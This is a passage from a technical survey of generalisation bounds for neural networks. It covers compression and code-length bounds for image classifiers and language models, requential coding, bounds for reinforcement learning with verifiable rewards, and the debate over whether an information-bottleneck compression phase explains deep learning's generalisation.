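p ≤ 1 − e^(−(L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n).

The table shows both bounds for n = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and δ = 0.05.

| Description length (bits) | Bound on the gap | Bound on the error with no training errors |
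|---|---|---|
| 430 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 68.5% |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | Vacuous |

The last row corresponds to a network with a million weights stored at 4 bits each. Its description would have to be shorter than about 173,000 bits, or 0.17 bits per weight, to bring the gap bound below 1. The description may refer to anything chosen before training, such as the architecture and the random initial weights, but everything the network has learned from the data adds to its length.

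A network that has memorised random labels cannot have a short description, because anyone with the images could use that description to recover the labels. Lotfi and colleagues show that the chance of compressing random labels by c or more bits is below 2^(1−c). For random labels on CIFAR-10, the bound on the generalisation gap is therefore about 1.07 or more, as it was with mutual information.

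### Compressed image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They used methods engineers had developed to fit networks onto small devices. They pruned the network by setting many of its weights to zero, rounded each remaining weight to one of a few shared values, and encoded the positions and values of these weights. They also added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, which let them subtract some bits from the description, much as in bits-back coding.

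For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues used a MobileNet, a small architecture for devices with limited computing power. They pruned 67% of its weights, which left a validation error of 40%. The final description took 350 kilobytes, or about 2.9 million bits, and the bound on the error was 96.5%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is non-vacuous but very loose. They estimated that a sharp bound would require a description of about 30 kilobytes.

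Pruned networks still have to store the position and value of every remaining weight. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues found a much shorter description by restricting training to a random subspace. They wrote the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random initialisation, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of trainable numbers. A receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so only w needs encoding. Lotfi and colleagues then rounded each entry of w to one of a few values, which they adjusted during training, and gave more frequent values shorter codes. For MNIST, w had 1,000 entries with seven possible values. They also counted the bits needed to specify their tuning choices. For example, picking the best of eight settings adds 3 bits.

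| Dataset | Random guessing | Pruned network: size (bits) | Pruned network: bound | Subspace network: size (bits) | Subspace network: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 51,000 | 46% | 3,100 | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | – | Vacuous | 9,800 | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | – | Vacuous | 34,000 | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 2.9 million | 96.5% | 379,000 | 93.5% |

(The text of the 2022 paper gives 94.1% for the last bound.)

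The bounds depended on the structure of the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% whatever the size of the subspace. When they shuffled the pixels instead, a convolutional network lost its advantage over a fully connected network with the same number of weights. The bounds were also similar with and without the randomness of SGD. On MNIST, the bound was 11.6% with SGD and 11.2% when each step used the whole training set. The corresponding bounds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were 74.7% and 75.3%. This suggests the noise in SGD is not essential to generalisation.

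The bounds did not explain why larger networks often generalise better. As Lotfi and colleagues widened their CIFAR-10 network, its description got longer and the bound worsened. The best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than training images.

### Does the guarantee extend to the original network?

Training could adjust only 3,500 numbers in the subspace network for CIFAR-10. The network's description length and bound together imply that it misclassified roughly a third of its training images, which ordinary networks fit perfectly. These errors account for more than half of the 58.2% bound.

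A guarantee for a compressed network does not by itself apply to the original, even if the two give the same answer on every training image. Suppose the original matches the compressed network on the training images but gives wrong answers on all other images. The guarantee still holds for the compressed network, but the original fails on almost every new image. A guarantee for the original would also need a limit on how often the two networks disagree on new data, as in the surrogate bounds of Bazinet and colleagues.

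The 2022 bounds show that these tasks have simple solutions that the architecture can represent and gradient descent can find. This makes it more plausible that ordinary training also finds a fairly simple function, but does not prove it. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether the performance of compressed networks can bound that of uncompressed ones.

### Adapting the bound to language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Its usual loss is cross-entropy, as for classifiers. This loss has no upper limit, so the code-length bound does not apply. The bound also requires independent examples, but the tokens in a text depend on each other.

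Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by smoothing the predictions. They mixed the model's probability p for each token with a uniform distribution over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

p_smoothed = (1 − α)p + α/V.

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α). With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and α = 0.01, the maximum loss is 22.3 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for guessing at random. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.015 bits.

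The bounds for large language models require independent examples, so each document counts as one example, with the loss averaged over its tokens. These models have far more weights than training documents, so a useful bound requires extreme compression. The compression method, SubLoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents the change in a large weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. SubLoRA also restricts these smaller matrices to a random subspace. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on how often the model's top guess for the next token is wrong, and a subspace alone left the training loss high. Combining them gave non-vacuous bounds for models with more than 800 million weights. Larger models had better bounds, unlike the image classifiers of 2022.

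However, SubLoRA models are poor stand-ins for ordinary language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that document-level bounds require compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades its performance.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues reduced the need for compression by counting tokens instead of documents in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). For each token, they compare the model's loss on that token with its expected loss over all the tokens that could have followed the same text. The difference has an expected value of zero whatever the earlier text was, even though tokens depend on each other, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how far a martingale can drift, much as Hoeffding's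 inequality does for independent examples. The resulting bound on the gap is proportional to √(L(h)/D), where D is the number of training tokens.

This guarantee covers the loss on fresh draws of each token after the same training context. It does not cover the loss on new documents, although predicting well in unfamiliar contexts is an important part of generalisation. If every context fully determined the next token, a fresh draw would always give the same token, and a model that had memorised the training text would have a gap of zero, however badly it predicted other texts. Real text is partly unpredictable, so the bound does detect memorised random continuations.

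### Bounds for compute-optimal models

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound and used it to study how generalisation changes with scale. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best way to use a fixed amount of computing power under the Chinchilla scaling laws. Their measure of complexity is the description length per training token, in nats:

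C = [L(h) ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ)]/D.

Here |K| is the number of settings they try when optimising the bound, and its contribution is negligible. With R̂ as the average training loss, the expected loss of the smoothed model is at most

R̂ + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C.

Azuma's inequality uses only the largest possible loss, so it multiplies √C by a factor of about ln V. The new inequality also uses Σ, which measures how much the token losses vary around the values expected under the model's own predictions. This lets ln V multiply C instead of √C, and C is smaller than √C when C is below 1. The √2 term comes from smoothing, with α set to about C/(1 + C).

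Suppose a model has 4 bits per weight, 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. C is then 4 × 0.693/20, or 0.139. The C ln V term is 1.50 nats per token and the smoothing term is 0.53, so together they add about 2 nats to the training loss. With these values, both terms are the same for a small model and a large one.

Finzi and colleagues tested the bound on the Pythia models, using checkpoints trained on close to 20 tokens per weight. They rounded the weights to 4 bits and added the resulting increase in training loss to the bound. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not quantise properly. For a training loss of about 2 nats, the bound is a little over 4 nats, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 4 nats to choosing among about 55.

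The bound improved as the models grew, partly because the training loss fell. The increase in loss from rounding and the variation in token losses also fell. On the fitted curve, the Σ√C term is about 0.28 nats at 70 million weights and 0.12 nats at 6.9 billion.

A 4-bit copy approximates an ordinarily trained network far better than a SubLoRA model does, because it is made from such a network and changes its loss by only a fraction of a nat. Its code is still wasteful, since it uses 4 bits for every weight even if the network has learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues therefore also estimated the information in the weights from the prequential regret. The estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, and their fit suggests it would fall below 4 bits per weight for models with 20 to 30 billion weights. These results are not guarantees, because regret is not the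 length of an actual code for the model.

### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a code for the trained model itself, whose length does not depend on the number of weights. A prequential code reproduces the exact training text, including all its unpredictable details. But training a good model does not require that particular text, since other text from the same distribution would also work. Requential coding therefore trains one model, the student, on text that the student itself generates. A second model, the teacher, trains on the real data and determines which of the student's texts to use.

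1. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student, training procedure and random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The shared seed makes the list identical on both sides.
3. The sender uses the teacher to select one of the candidates. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batch has the same distribution as text generated by the teacher.
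4. The sender transmits the number of the chosen candidate.
5. Both sides train their copy of the student on that batch and repeat the process. The receiver ends up with the trained student without ever needing the teacher or the real data.

The expected cost of a selection is at most

KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits,

where KL is the divergence of the teacher's distribution over batches from the student's. Suppose the student gives equal probability to 1,024 texts, while the teacher gives equal probability to only 64 of them. On average, one candidate in 16 is acceptable, so specifying its position takes about log₂ 16, or 4 bits, plus some overhead. This matches the KL divergence. A prequential code would use 10 bits to specify one particular text. If the teacher and student agreed completely, the first candidate would always do and the KL would be zero.

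Each batch in the experiments contained more than 100,000 tokens, so the overhead was negligible. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent training steps. They also periodically reset the teacher to match the student, then trained the teacher on real data until it returned to its previous loss. This usually brought the two models' predictions closer together.

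They tested the code on models with about 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. The datasets were OpenWebText split into characters, small greyscale images split into pixels, and FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code. It took fewer than 4 bits per weight on all three datasets, though the margin was smaller on FineWeb. The prequential codes were longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights, and even the prequential regret was much larger than the requential code length.

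Larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. The same was true of ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. A network with very many weights can therefore compute a simple function. Qiu and colleagues caution that part of the advantage may come from the extra computation used to encode larger models, and that smaller models might also have shorter codes if the sender and receiver used more computation.

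### Generalisation bounds from requential codes

Qiu and colleagues used these code lengths in the bound of Finzi and colleagues. At 20 tokens per weight, the bounds improved with model size and were tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit code, which assumes that rounding does not affect the loss. On OpenWebText, the bound for a model with 247 million weights was only 0.26 nats above its training loss, which implies a code of less than half a bit per weight. With 4 bits per weight, the same formula would add at least 1.16 nats. Random guessing among the 96 characters has a loss of 4.56 nats.

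On the image and FineWeb datasets, bits per weight fell as a power of model size once Qiu and colleagues excluded the smallest models. If the trend continues, C will approach zero and the guaranteed gap will vanish as models grow. This extrapolates from models with up to about a billion weights. The trend suggests that larger models keep generalising well because, as weights and training tokens grow in proportion, the information needed to describe the model grows more slowly than either.

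The results were different when the teacher made several passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms rose faster, and the best bound came after about one pass. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. However, the requential code can only get longer during training, even if the student forgets some of what it learned earlier. The bound can therefore get worse because the code still includes forgotten information, not just because the model has memorised more. The mutual-information bounds for noisy training have the same drawback.

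The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher that trained on the real data. The student's loss stays close to the teacher's, and the small KL divergence between them means they make similar predictions on text the teacher generates. The small divergence is better evidence of similarity than equal training losses, but it does not bound the teacher's loss on real text. The guarantee covers a deployed model directly only if it was trained with the same kind of selection.

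The code is also far too slow for transmitting a model. A standard selection method needs about 2^KL candidates per batch, where KL is the divergence between teacher and student in bits. If they differ by 0.01 bits per token, a batch of 500,000 tokens has a divergence of 5,000 bits and needs about 2^5,000 candidates. Smaller batches reduce the search but lengthen the code. The generalisation bound requires only that a short code exists, so its length can be calculated by sampling directly from the teacher, without the search. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The code length varies randomly, but Qiu and colleagues estimate that for a model with 100 million weights the variation is below 1% with 99% probability.

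A short requential code reflects how readily the student learns what the teacher has learned. Its definition does not require good predictions on new real data, as that of a short prequential code does, so it comes closer to an independent explanation of generalisation. It does not explain why neural networks learn so efficiently from natural data.

The same codes can be used to study datasets. In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues introduced epiplexity, the amount of information in a dataset that a model with limited computing power can learn, excluding its random content. Qiu and colleagues estimated epiplexity as the requential code length after one pass through 5 billion tokens. Random strings and simple repeating strings had little learnable information, images had much more, and text had the most. Prequential code lengths were similar for random strings, images and text, because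 these lengths also include the unpredictable content.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Researchers have also extended code-length bounds to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives lower bounds on the accuracy of such models.

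The main difficulty is that the model's answers are random even for a fixed prompt. Zhu and colleagues separated this randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. Instead of sampling the next token from the model's probabilities, one adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to every token's score and picks the highest total. This gives exactly the same distribution of answers. Since the noise does not depend on the model, the usual union bound still works. For a reward between 0 and 1, the expected reward is at least the average training reward minus

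(1 + 1/√k)·√[(B ln 2 + 2 ln B + ln(2/δ))/(2m)],

where m is the number of training prompts, k is the number of answers sampled for each prompt and B is the number of bits needed to describe the change in the model's weights.

Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion weights, and trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers. The student used TinyLoRA, a version of LoRA with very few trainable numbers, each of which they rounded to one of five values. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher can be as complex as necessary. Without the teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

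They tested the method on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using about 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts in each area. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. In the three areas with the fewest prompts, the description length lowered the guarantee by 7 or 8 points. By the formula above, this corresponds to an update of very roughly 7,000 bits, or less than a kilobyte. The student retained 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, but the guarantee does not cover the teacher.

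The bound covers only what the model learned during this final stage, because the description of the update leaves out pretraining. It also assumes that the base model does not depend on the training prompts, which is hard to verify when public problem collections may have been in its pretraining data. Some of the improvement over the base model may come from learning the required answer format. For example, a correct answer to a general-knowledge question counted only if it appeared inside a particular marker. Learning such a rule takes few bits and generalises easily, but it does not improve the model's reasoning.

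## The information bottleneck and compression inside hidden layers

The information bottleneck describes what a hidden layer retains about each input, whereas a code length describes what the network's weights contain. According to the best-known theory based on the bottleneck, deep networks generalise because their hidden layers discard input details that do not help predict the label.

### The bottleneck objective

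Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for summarising data. An encoder turns an input X into a representation T without seeing the label Y, and the encoding may be partly random. The best encoder minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits T retains about the input, and the second contains the number of bits T provides about the label. One more bit about the label justifies keeping up to β more bits about the input.

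Suppose every image belongs to one of four equally common types, and the label is "cat" with probability 99%, 90%, 10% or 1%, depending on the type. The table compares three encoders.

| What T records | I(X;T) (bits) | I(T;Y) (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Whether "cat" is the likelier label | 1 | 0.693 |
| The exact type | 2 | 0.725 |

Recording the exact type takes a second bit but adds only 0.032 bits of information about the label, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 31. If β is below about 1.4, the best of the three encoders records nothing.

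T depends on the label only through the input, so I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T). This is an instance of the data processing inequality, and it means that recording nothing is always optimal when β is 1 or less. For larger β, the best encoder satisfies

p(t|x) ∝ p(t) e^(−β KL(p(y|x)||p(y|t))),

with the divergence in nats. It tends to send an input to a representation with similar label probabilities, and it treats two inputs with the same label probabilities alike, however different they look. If X, Y and T take finitely many values and their probabilities are known, one can solve the equations by repeated substitution, though this may find only a local optimum. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* describes the problem as seemingly impossible to solve for complicated distributions, even numerically.

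In many classification tasks the input fully determines the label. Setting T = Y is then optimal for every β above 1, so varying β does not give a range of trade-offs between compression and prediction.

### The experiment of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby

In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed using this trade-off to analyse each layer of a deep network. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then measured it during training in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Their network sorted 4,096 equally likely input patterns, each with 12 components, into two classes. Its layers had 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, and the hidden units applied the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

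To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit's output fell into. They then plotted I(X;T) on the horizontal axis against I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. In this "information plane", each layer traces a curve as training proceeds. At first the curves moved up and to the right, as the layers gained information about both the input and the label. They then moved slowly to the left, as I(X;T) fell while I(T;Y) stayed roughly constant. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made three claims:

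1. Training has a short fitting phase followed by a long compression phase.
2. Compression is the reason deep networks generalise well.
3. The randomness of SGD causes the compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby based their third claim on how the gradients change during training. Early on, the average gradient is large compared with its variation across examples, so the weights drift in a consistent direction. Later the variation dominates, and the weights diffuse at random. They argued that this diffusion spreads the weights as widely as a low training error allows, which they thought would maximise H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input, and so lower I(X;T).

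Even in their experiments, compression did not always help. When they trained the network on only 5% of the data, compression also removed information about the labels.

### How the bins can produce compression

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested the three claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) and concluded that none holds in general. They expanded the analysis in an updated version with the same title (2019).

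The first problem is measuring I(X;T). Its true value is infinite for continuous inputs, and for 4,096 distinct patterns it stays at 12 bits for almost any weights. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted the information after binning the layer's outputs. Because the network is deterministic, this equals the entropy of the binned outputs, so it depends on how evenly the outputs spread over the bins.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit that computes tanh(wX), where X follows a standard Gaussian distribution. With 30 bins and w = 0.1, the outputs occupy a few bins around zero, and the entropy of the binned output is about 2.6 bits. With w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over all the bins, and the entropy rises to about 4.9 bits. With w = 100, nearly all of them fall into the two outermost bins, and the entropy drops to about 1.2 bits. Weights usually start small and grow during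 training, so the binned information rises and then falls. The exact output still determines the input throughout, because tanh never maps two inputs to the same output.

When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly along each unit's total input instead of its output, the same tanh network showed no compression in most layers. This spacing made the bins much narrower near outputs of −1 and 1. At full machine precision, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers. It fell only in the smallest, topmost layers near the end of training, where the computer could no longer distinguish some outputs.

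Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, varied the bin width in the same network. The curves rose and fell with wide bins but flattened out at 8.3 nats (the same 12 bits) with narrow ones.

### Testing the three claims

Saxe and colleagues tested for two phases by replacing tanh with ReLU and dividing the range of its outputs into 100 bins. I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. A ReLU unit maps all negative inputs to zero, so they fall into one bin, but its positive outputs have no upper limit and spread over more bins as the weights grow.

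The result also held in larger networks and with other estimators of mutual information. Saxe and colleagues trained larger networks on MNIST and estimated the information by treating the hidden outputs as a mixture of Gaussians. The tanh network compressed, while the ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, which used sigmoid units that saturate at both ends. On the original task, an estimator based on distances between neighbouring points gave the same contrast between tanh and ReLU. Softsign, which saturates more gently than tanh, produced less compression.

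The link to generalisation also failed, because they found networks with every combination of the two properties.

| Network | Did I(X;T) fall after its initial rise? | Performance on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, original task | Yes | Good |
| ReLU, original task | No | Good |
| Tanh, 30% of the data | Yes | Modest overfitting |
| Linear, as many examples as inputs | No | Substantial overfitting |

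The linear network was trained to imitate another linear network whose outputs contained noise. The trained network's hidden outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, so Saxe and colleagues could calculate I(X;T) exactly by assuming that Gaussian noise was added to those hidden outputs. Linear networks that generalised well showed no compression either.

The added noise also makes the estimate depend on the scale of the weights. Suppose a network multiplies a standard Gaussian input by w₁ and then by w₂. Dividing w₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But if w₁ starts at 1 and the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated information in the hidden unit falls from 3.3 bits to 0.5. Flatness measures based on curvature have the same defect.

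To test the role of gradient noise, Saxe and colleagues removed the randomness of SGD by training networks on the whole dataset at every step. The tanh networks compressed as before, and the ReLU networks still did not. The shift from drift to diffusion also occurred in networks that never compressed. The theoretical argument fails too, because diffusion creates uncertainty about the weights across different training runs, whereas H(X|T) concerns uncertainty about the input to one trained network. A wide spread of weights across runs does not imply that any one network discards information about its inputs.

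A network may still need to ignore some inputs to predict well. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while its total information about the input was not compressed. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

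Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. But a better estimator alone cannot settle the dispute, because the true value is infinite or constant until someone chooses a bin width or a noise level, and that choice defines the quantity being estimated.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, during training and afterwards, which made I(X;T) finite and dependent on the weights. A little noise did not hurt performance. On MNIST, a convolutional network made about 50 validation errors without noise and 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, but 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

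One of their examples has a single noisy tanh unit and four equally likely inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and 3 belongs to the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output and I(X;T) is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs separate, and once they are too far apart for the noise to blur them together, I(X;T) reaches log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With more training, tanh pushes the three outputs from the same class towards −1 until the noise hides the differences between them. This leaves two clusters with probabilities of ¾ and ¼, and I(X;T) falls to 0.81 bits.

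The same happened in a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. I(X;T) rose as the hidden representations spread out and fell as those from the same class clustered together. In networks without noise, the binned entropy also tracked this clustering. The original experiment had therefore detected a real geometric change in the hidden layers, but no information had been lost.

Clustering can also occur without saturation. Using this new estimator, Goldfeld and colleagues found compression in a linear version of the network, whose layers projected the data into fewer dimensions. They also constructed a two-unit example that compressed with leaky ReLU, which does not saturate. These results go against the view that compression needs saturating units, though a noisy ReLU version of the original network showed almost no compression.

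Clustering did not reliably track generalisation. The noisy tanh network reached 97% test accuracy, but its test loss began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two of its layers were still compressing. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the units from saturating, compression almost vanished, the test loss no longer rose and accuracy was 98%. This is only one small network, but it is a counterexample to the idea that generalisation requires compression.

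In larger networks, the binned estimate for a whole layer may not reveal clustering. In the convolutional MNIST network, even with two bins per unit, almost every image had its own combination of bins at every layer throughout training. Clustering was visible only in individual units and in the distances between representations.

### The missing cost of learning the encoder

The case for compression also has a theoretical part. Suppose that an encoder sorts inputs into K groups, and a classifier gives each group one of two labels. There are 2^K such classifiers, so K bits are enough to specify one, and the code-length bound limits its generalisation gap. If T carries I(X;T) bits about the input, there are roughly 2^I(X;T) typical groups. This reasoning led Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues to conjecture in 2019 that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

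gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ))/(2n)].

With n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and 10 bits of information, the limit would be about 10 percentage points. Removing one bit from T would lower the limit about as much as doubling the training set.

The argument works only if the encoder is fixed before anyone sees the training data, but in an ordinary network the hidden layers learn from the same examples as the final classifier. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi et al., 2019) shows what can go wrong. In a task with two equally common classes, where the input determines the label, an encoder could memorise the training set and output the correct label for every training input. Its representation is a single bit, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit, and the final classifier only has to copy that bit.

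Suppose this encoder gives arbitrary answers on all other inputs. It makes no training errors but is wrong on about half of new examples, a gap of about 50 percentage points. With 50,000 examples, the conjectured formula would limit the gap to less than 1 point. The number of bits in T measures how finely the encoder divides the inputs, but not how much information from the training set went into choosing that division.

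Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also proved a valid bound for two-class problems that uses the entropy of the raw input, H(X), in place of I(X;T). The bound gives a useful guarantee only with more than about 2^H(X) examples, which is more than anyone could collect for ordinary images.

### A theorem with both costs

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues added the missing cost in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* They first improved the bound for a fixed encoder. Their version replaces 2^I(X;T) with I(X;T|Y), the information that T retains about the input beyond what the label already provides. In the bottleneck setting,

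I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

Unlike I(X;T), this quantity can be zero even when T predicts the label perfectly. It also appears in the bound directly rather than as an exponent, so 10 bits count as 10 instead of 2^10, or 1,024.

Their main theorem covers encoders trained on S. Let φ_l be the encoder formed by the first l layers, and T_l its output. With high probability over the training set, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most about

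√[(I(X;T_l|Y) + I(φ_l;S) + 1)/n].

The new term, I(φ_l;S), measures how much information the encoder contains about the training set S, and is closely related to code length. The bound holds for every hidden layer, so one can use the layer that gives the smallest value. A deeper layer cannot retain more total information about the input than a shallower one, but its encoder includes more trained weights, so it may contain more information about S.

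If the memorising encoder has stored 50,000 random two-class labels, the new term, I(φ_l;S), is at least 50,000 bits, or one bit per example, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Like I(S;W), however, I(φ_l;S) counts information that never affects a prediction.

The theorem supports the bottleneck most clearly when the encoder was trained on other data, as with a frozen pretrained network to which a few new trainable layers are added. I(φ_l;S) is then zero, and a smaller I(X;T_l|Y) gives a tighter bound. If the encoder is also trained on S, reducing I(X;T_l|Y) tightens the bound only if I(φ_l;S) does not rise enough to offset the reduction.

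Kawaguchi and colleagues state that controlling the bottleneck is one way to limit the gap, but not the only way. Their theorem includes an alternative for the output layer that has no bottleneck term and depends only on the information that the whole network contains about S, much like Xu and Raginsky's bound. The theorem does not show that SGD makes either term small. In their experiments, estimates of these terms predicted the gap well, but this is only indirect evidence about the effect of SGD.

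### Synergy and other reformulations

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, changed the quantity to be compressed. They start from synergy, the information that several features provide together but not separately. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two random bits differ. Neither bit alone says anything about the label, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit. If the label simply copies one of the bits, the synergy is zero. For N features, they define it as

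I(X;Y) − (1/N) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Y) + I(Xᵢ;Y)],

where Xᵢ is one feature and X₋ᵢ is all the others.

Their generalised bottleneck maximises

I(Z;Y) − (1/(2βN)) Σᵢ [I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q)],

where Z is the network's prediction. Q is a variable that gives more weight to pairs of predictions and labels that occur together more often than chance would produce. The sum penalises predictions that one could make from single features, or from all the features but one.

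Westphal and colleagues repeated Saxe and colleagues' experiment with five activation functions. The standard estimate of I(X;T) showed compression only for tanh, while the new penalty fell during training for all five. It also fell in ResNets with 20 to 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, after the team reduced each image to 50 components. In a separate test on ResNets, they measured synergy, which is how much the predictions depended on the interaction between an image and random cropping or flipping. Networks with more synergy had smaller generalisation gaps, with a correlation of −0.79.

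These results do not support the original claim about hidden layers. The new penalty involves only inputs, predictions and labels, so it gives one curve per network instead of one per layer. The estimates in the main experiments still rely on binning. Westphal and colleagues prove that their objective is never smaller than the original if the network fits its training data perfectly. But under that assumption Z, Q and Y are all the same, so the penalty depends only on the data. Two networks that fit the same training set perfectly would get the same value on it, even if one had only memorised the labels.

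Other researchers use the bottleneck as a design tool. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a bottleneck penalty to the training objective of networks that first predict a set of human-readable concepts and then predict the label from them. The penalty limits how much the concepts reveal about the rest of the input. Such a penalty can be useful whether or not ordinary training compresses anything. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still describes the evidence for a compression phase in ordinary training as inconsistent and the phase's causal link to generalisation as doubtful.

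### Compression in language models

In *Learning is Forgetting*, the largest test so far, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in language models. They used checkpoints of OLMo2, an open family of models, and 10,000 samples of web text. In their main analysis, X is the current token and Y is the next one.

Ordinary bins would take too much memory at this scale, so the method uses a soft version. It scales each hidden vector to length 1 and compares its direction with a set of random directions. Each vector then counts partly towards every direction, and more towards the closest ones. The entropy of the averaged counts replaces the binned entropy, and the estimate for a model is an average over its layers.

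The models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights showed both phases. Information about the current and next tokens rose first, and information about the current token then fell as the training loss levelled off. The model with 1 billion weights completed the first phase but did not compress meaningfully afterwards. When Conklin and colleagues defined X and Y by sequences of three or four tokens, information about both the preceding and the following text fell in the second phase. This departs from the original theory, in which compression leaves the useful information intact.

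They then compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks. The ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), their measure of how efficiently a model compresses, had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance. I(X;T) alone had a correlation of −0.38, and I(T;Y) alone had almost none. The strongest predictor, at 0.76, was how much information the hidden vectors contained about whether human raters had preferred or rejected a response.

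This is evidence that compression accompanies good performance, but it is only weak evidence about the generalisation gap. A benchmark score also reflects how much a model learned in the first place, and better training could improve both the score and the ratio. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of efficiency. The data processing inequality allows a maximum of 1, but when the next token is uncertain, even the best possible encoder may fall short of that. In the example with four types of image, the encoder that records only whether "cat" is likelier has a ratio of 0.69, even though it uses its single bit well.

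Intervening on the network would be a stronger test. *IBNorm* (2025) introduces a way of rescaling hidden outputs that encourages compression, and tests it in small language models, including a Llama model with 130 million weights and GPT-2 with 124 million. By its estimates, the layers kept information that helped predict the next token and suppressed other information. Stronger compression could improve results on difficult benchmarks. But the rescaling may also affect how easily the networks train, so the improvement need not come from compression.

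Residual connections in language models work against compression, because each layer adds its output to its input and so information can easily pass through unchanged. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes this and cites recent findings that even late layers contain very rich information. Both observations can be consistent with the results for OLMo2. Hidden vectors for the same token can move closer together, which lowers a coarse estimate of I(X;T), while the small differences between them still carry details of the text.

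## How the frameworks translate into one another

Mutual information, PAC-Bayes and code length, unlike the bottleneck, all concern the weights. Each measures how many bits it takes to describe the trained weights with a code that does not depend on the training set, and they differ mainly in the choice of code.

### The best possible prior

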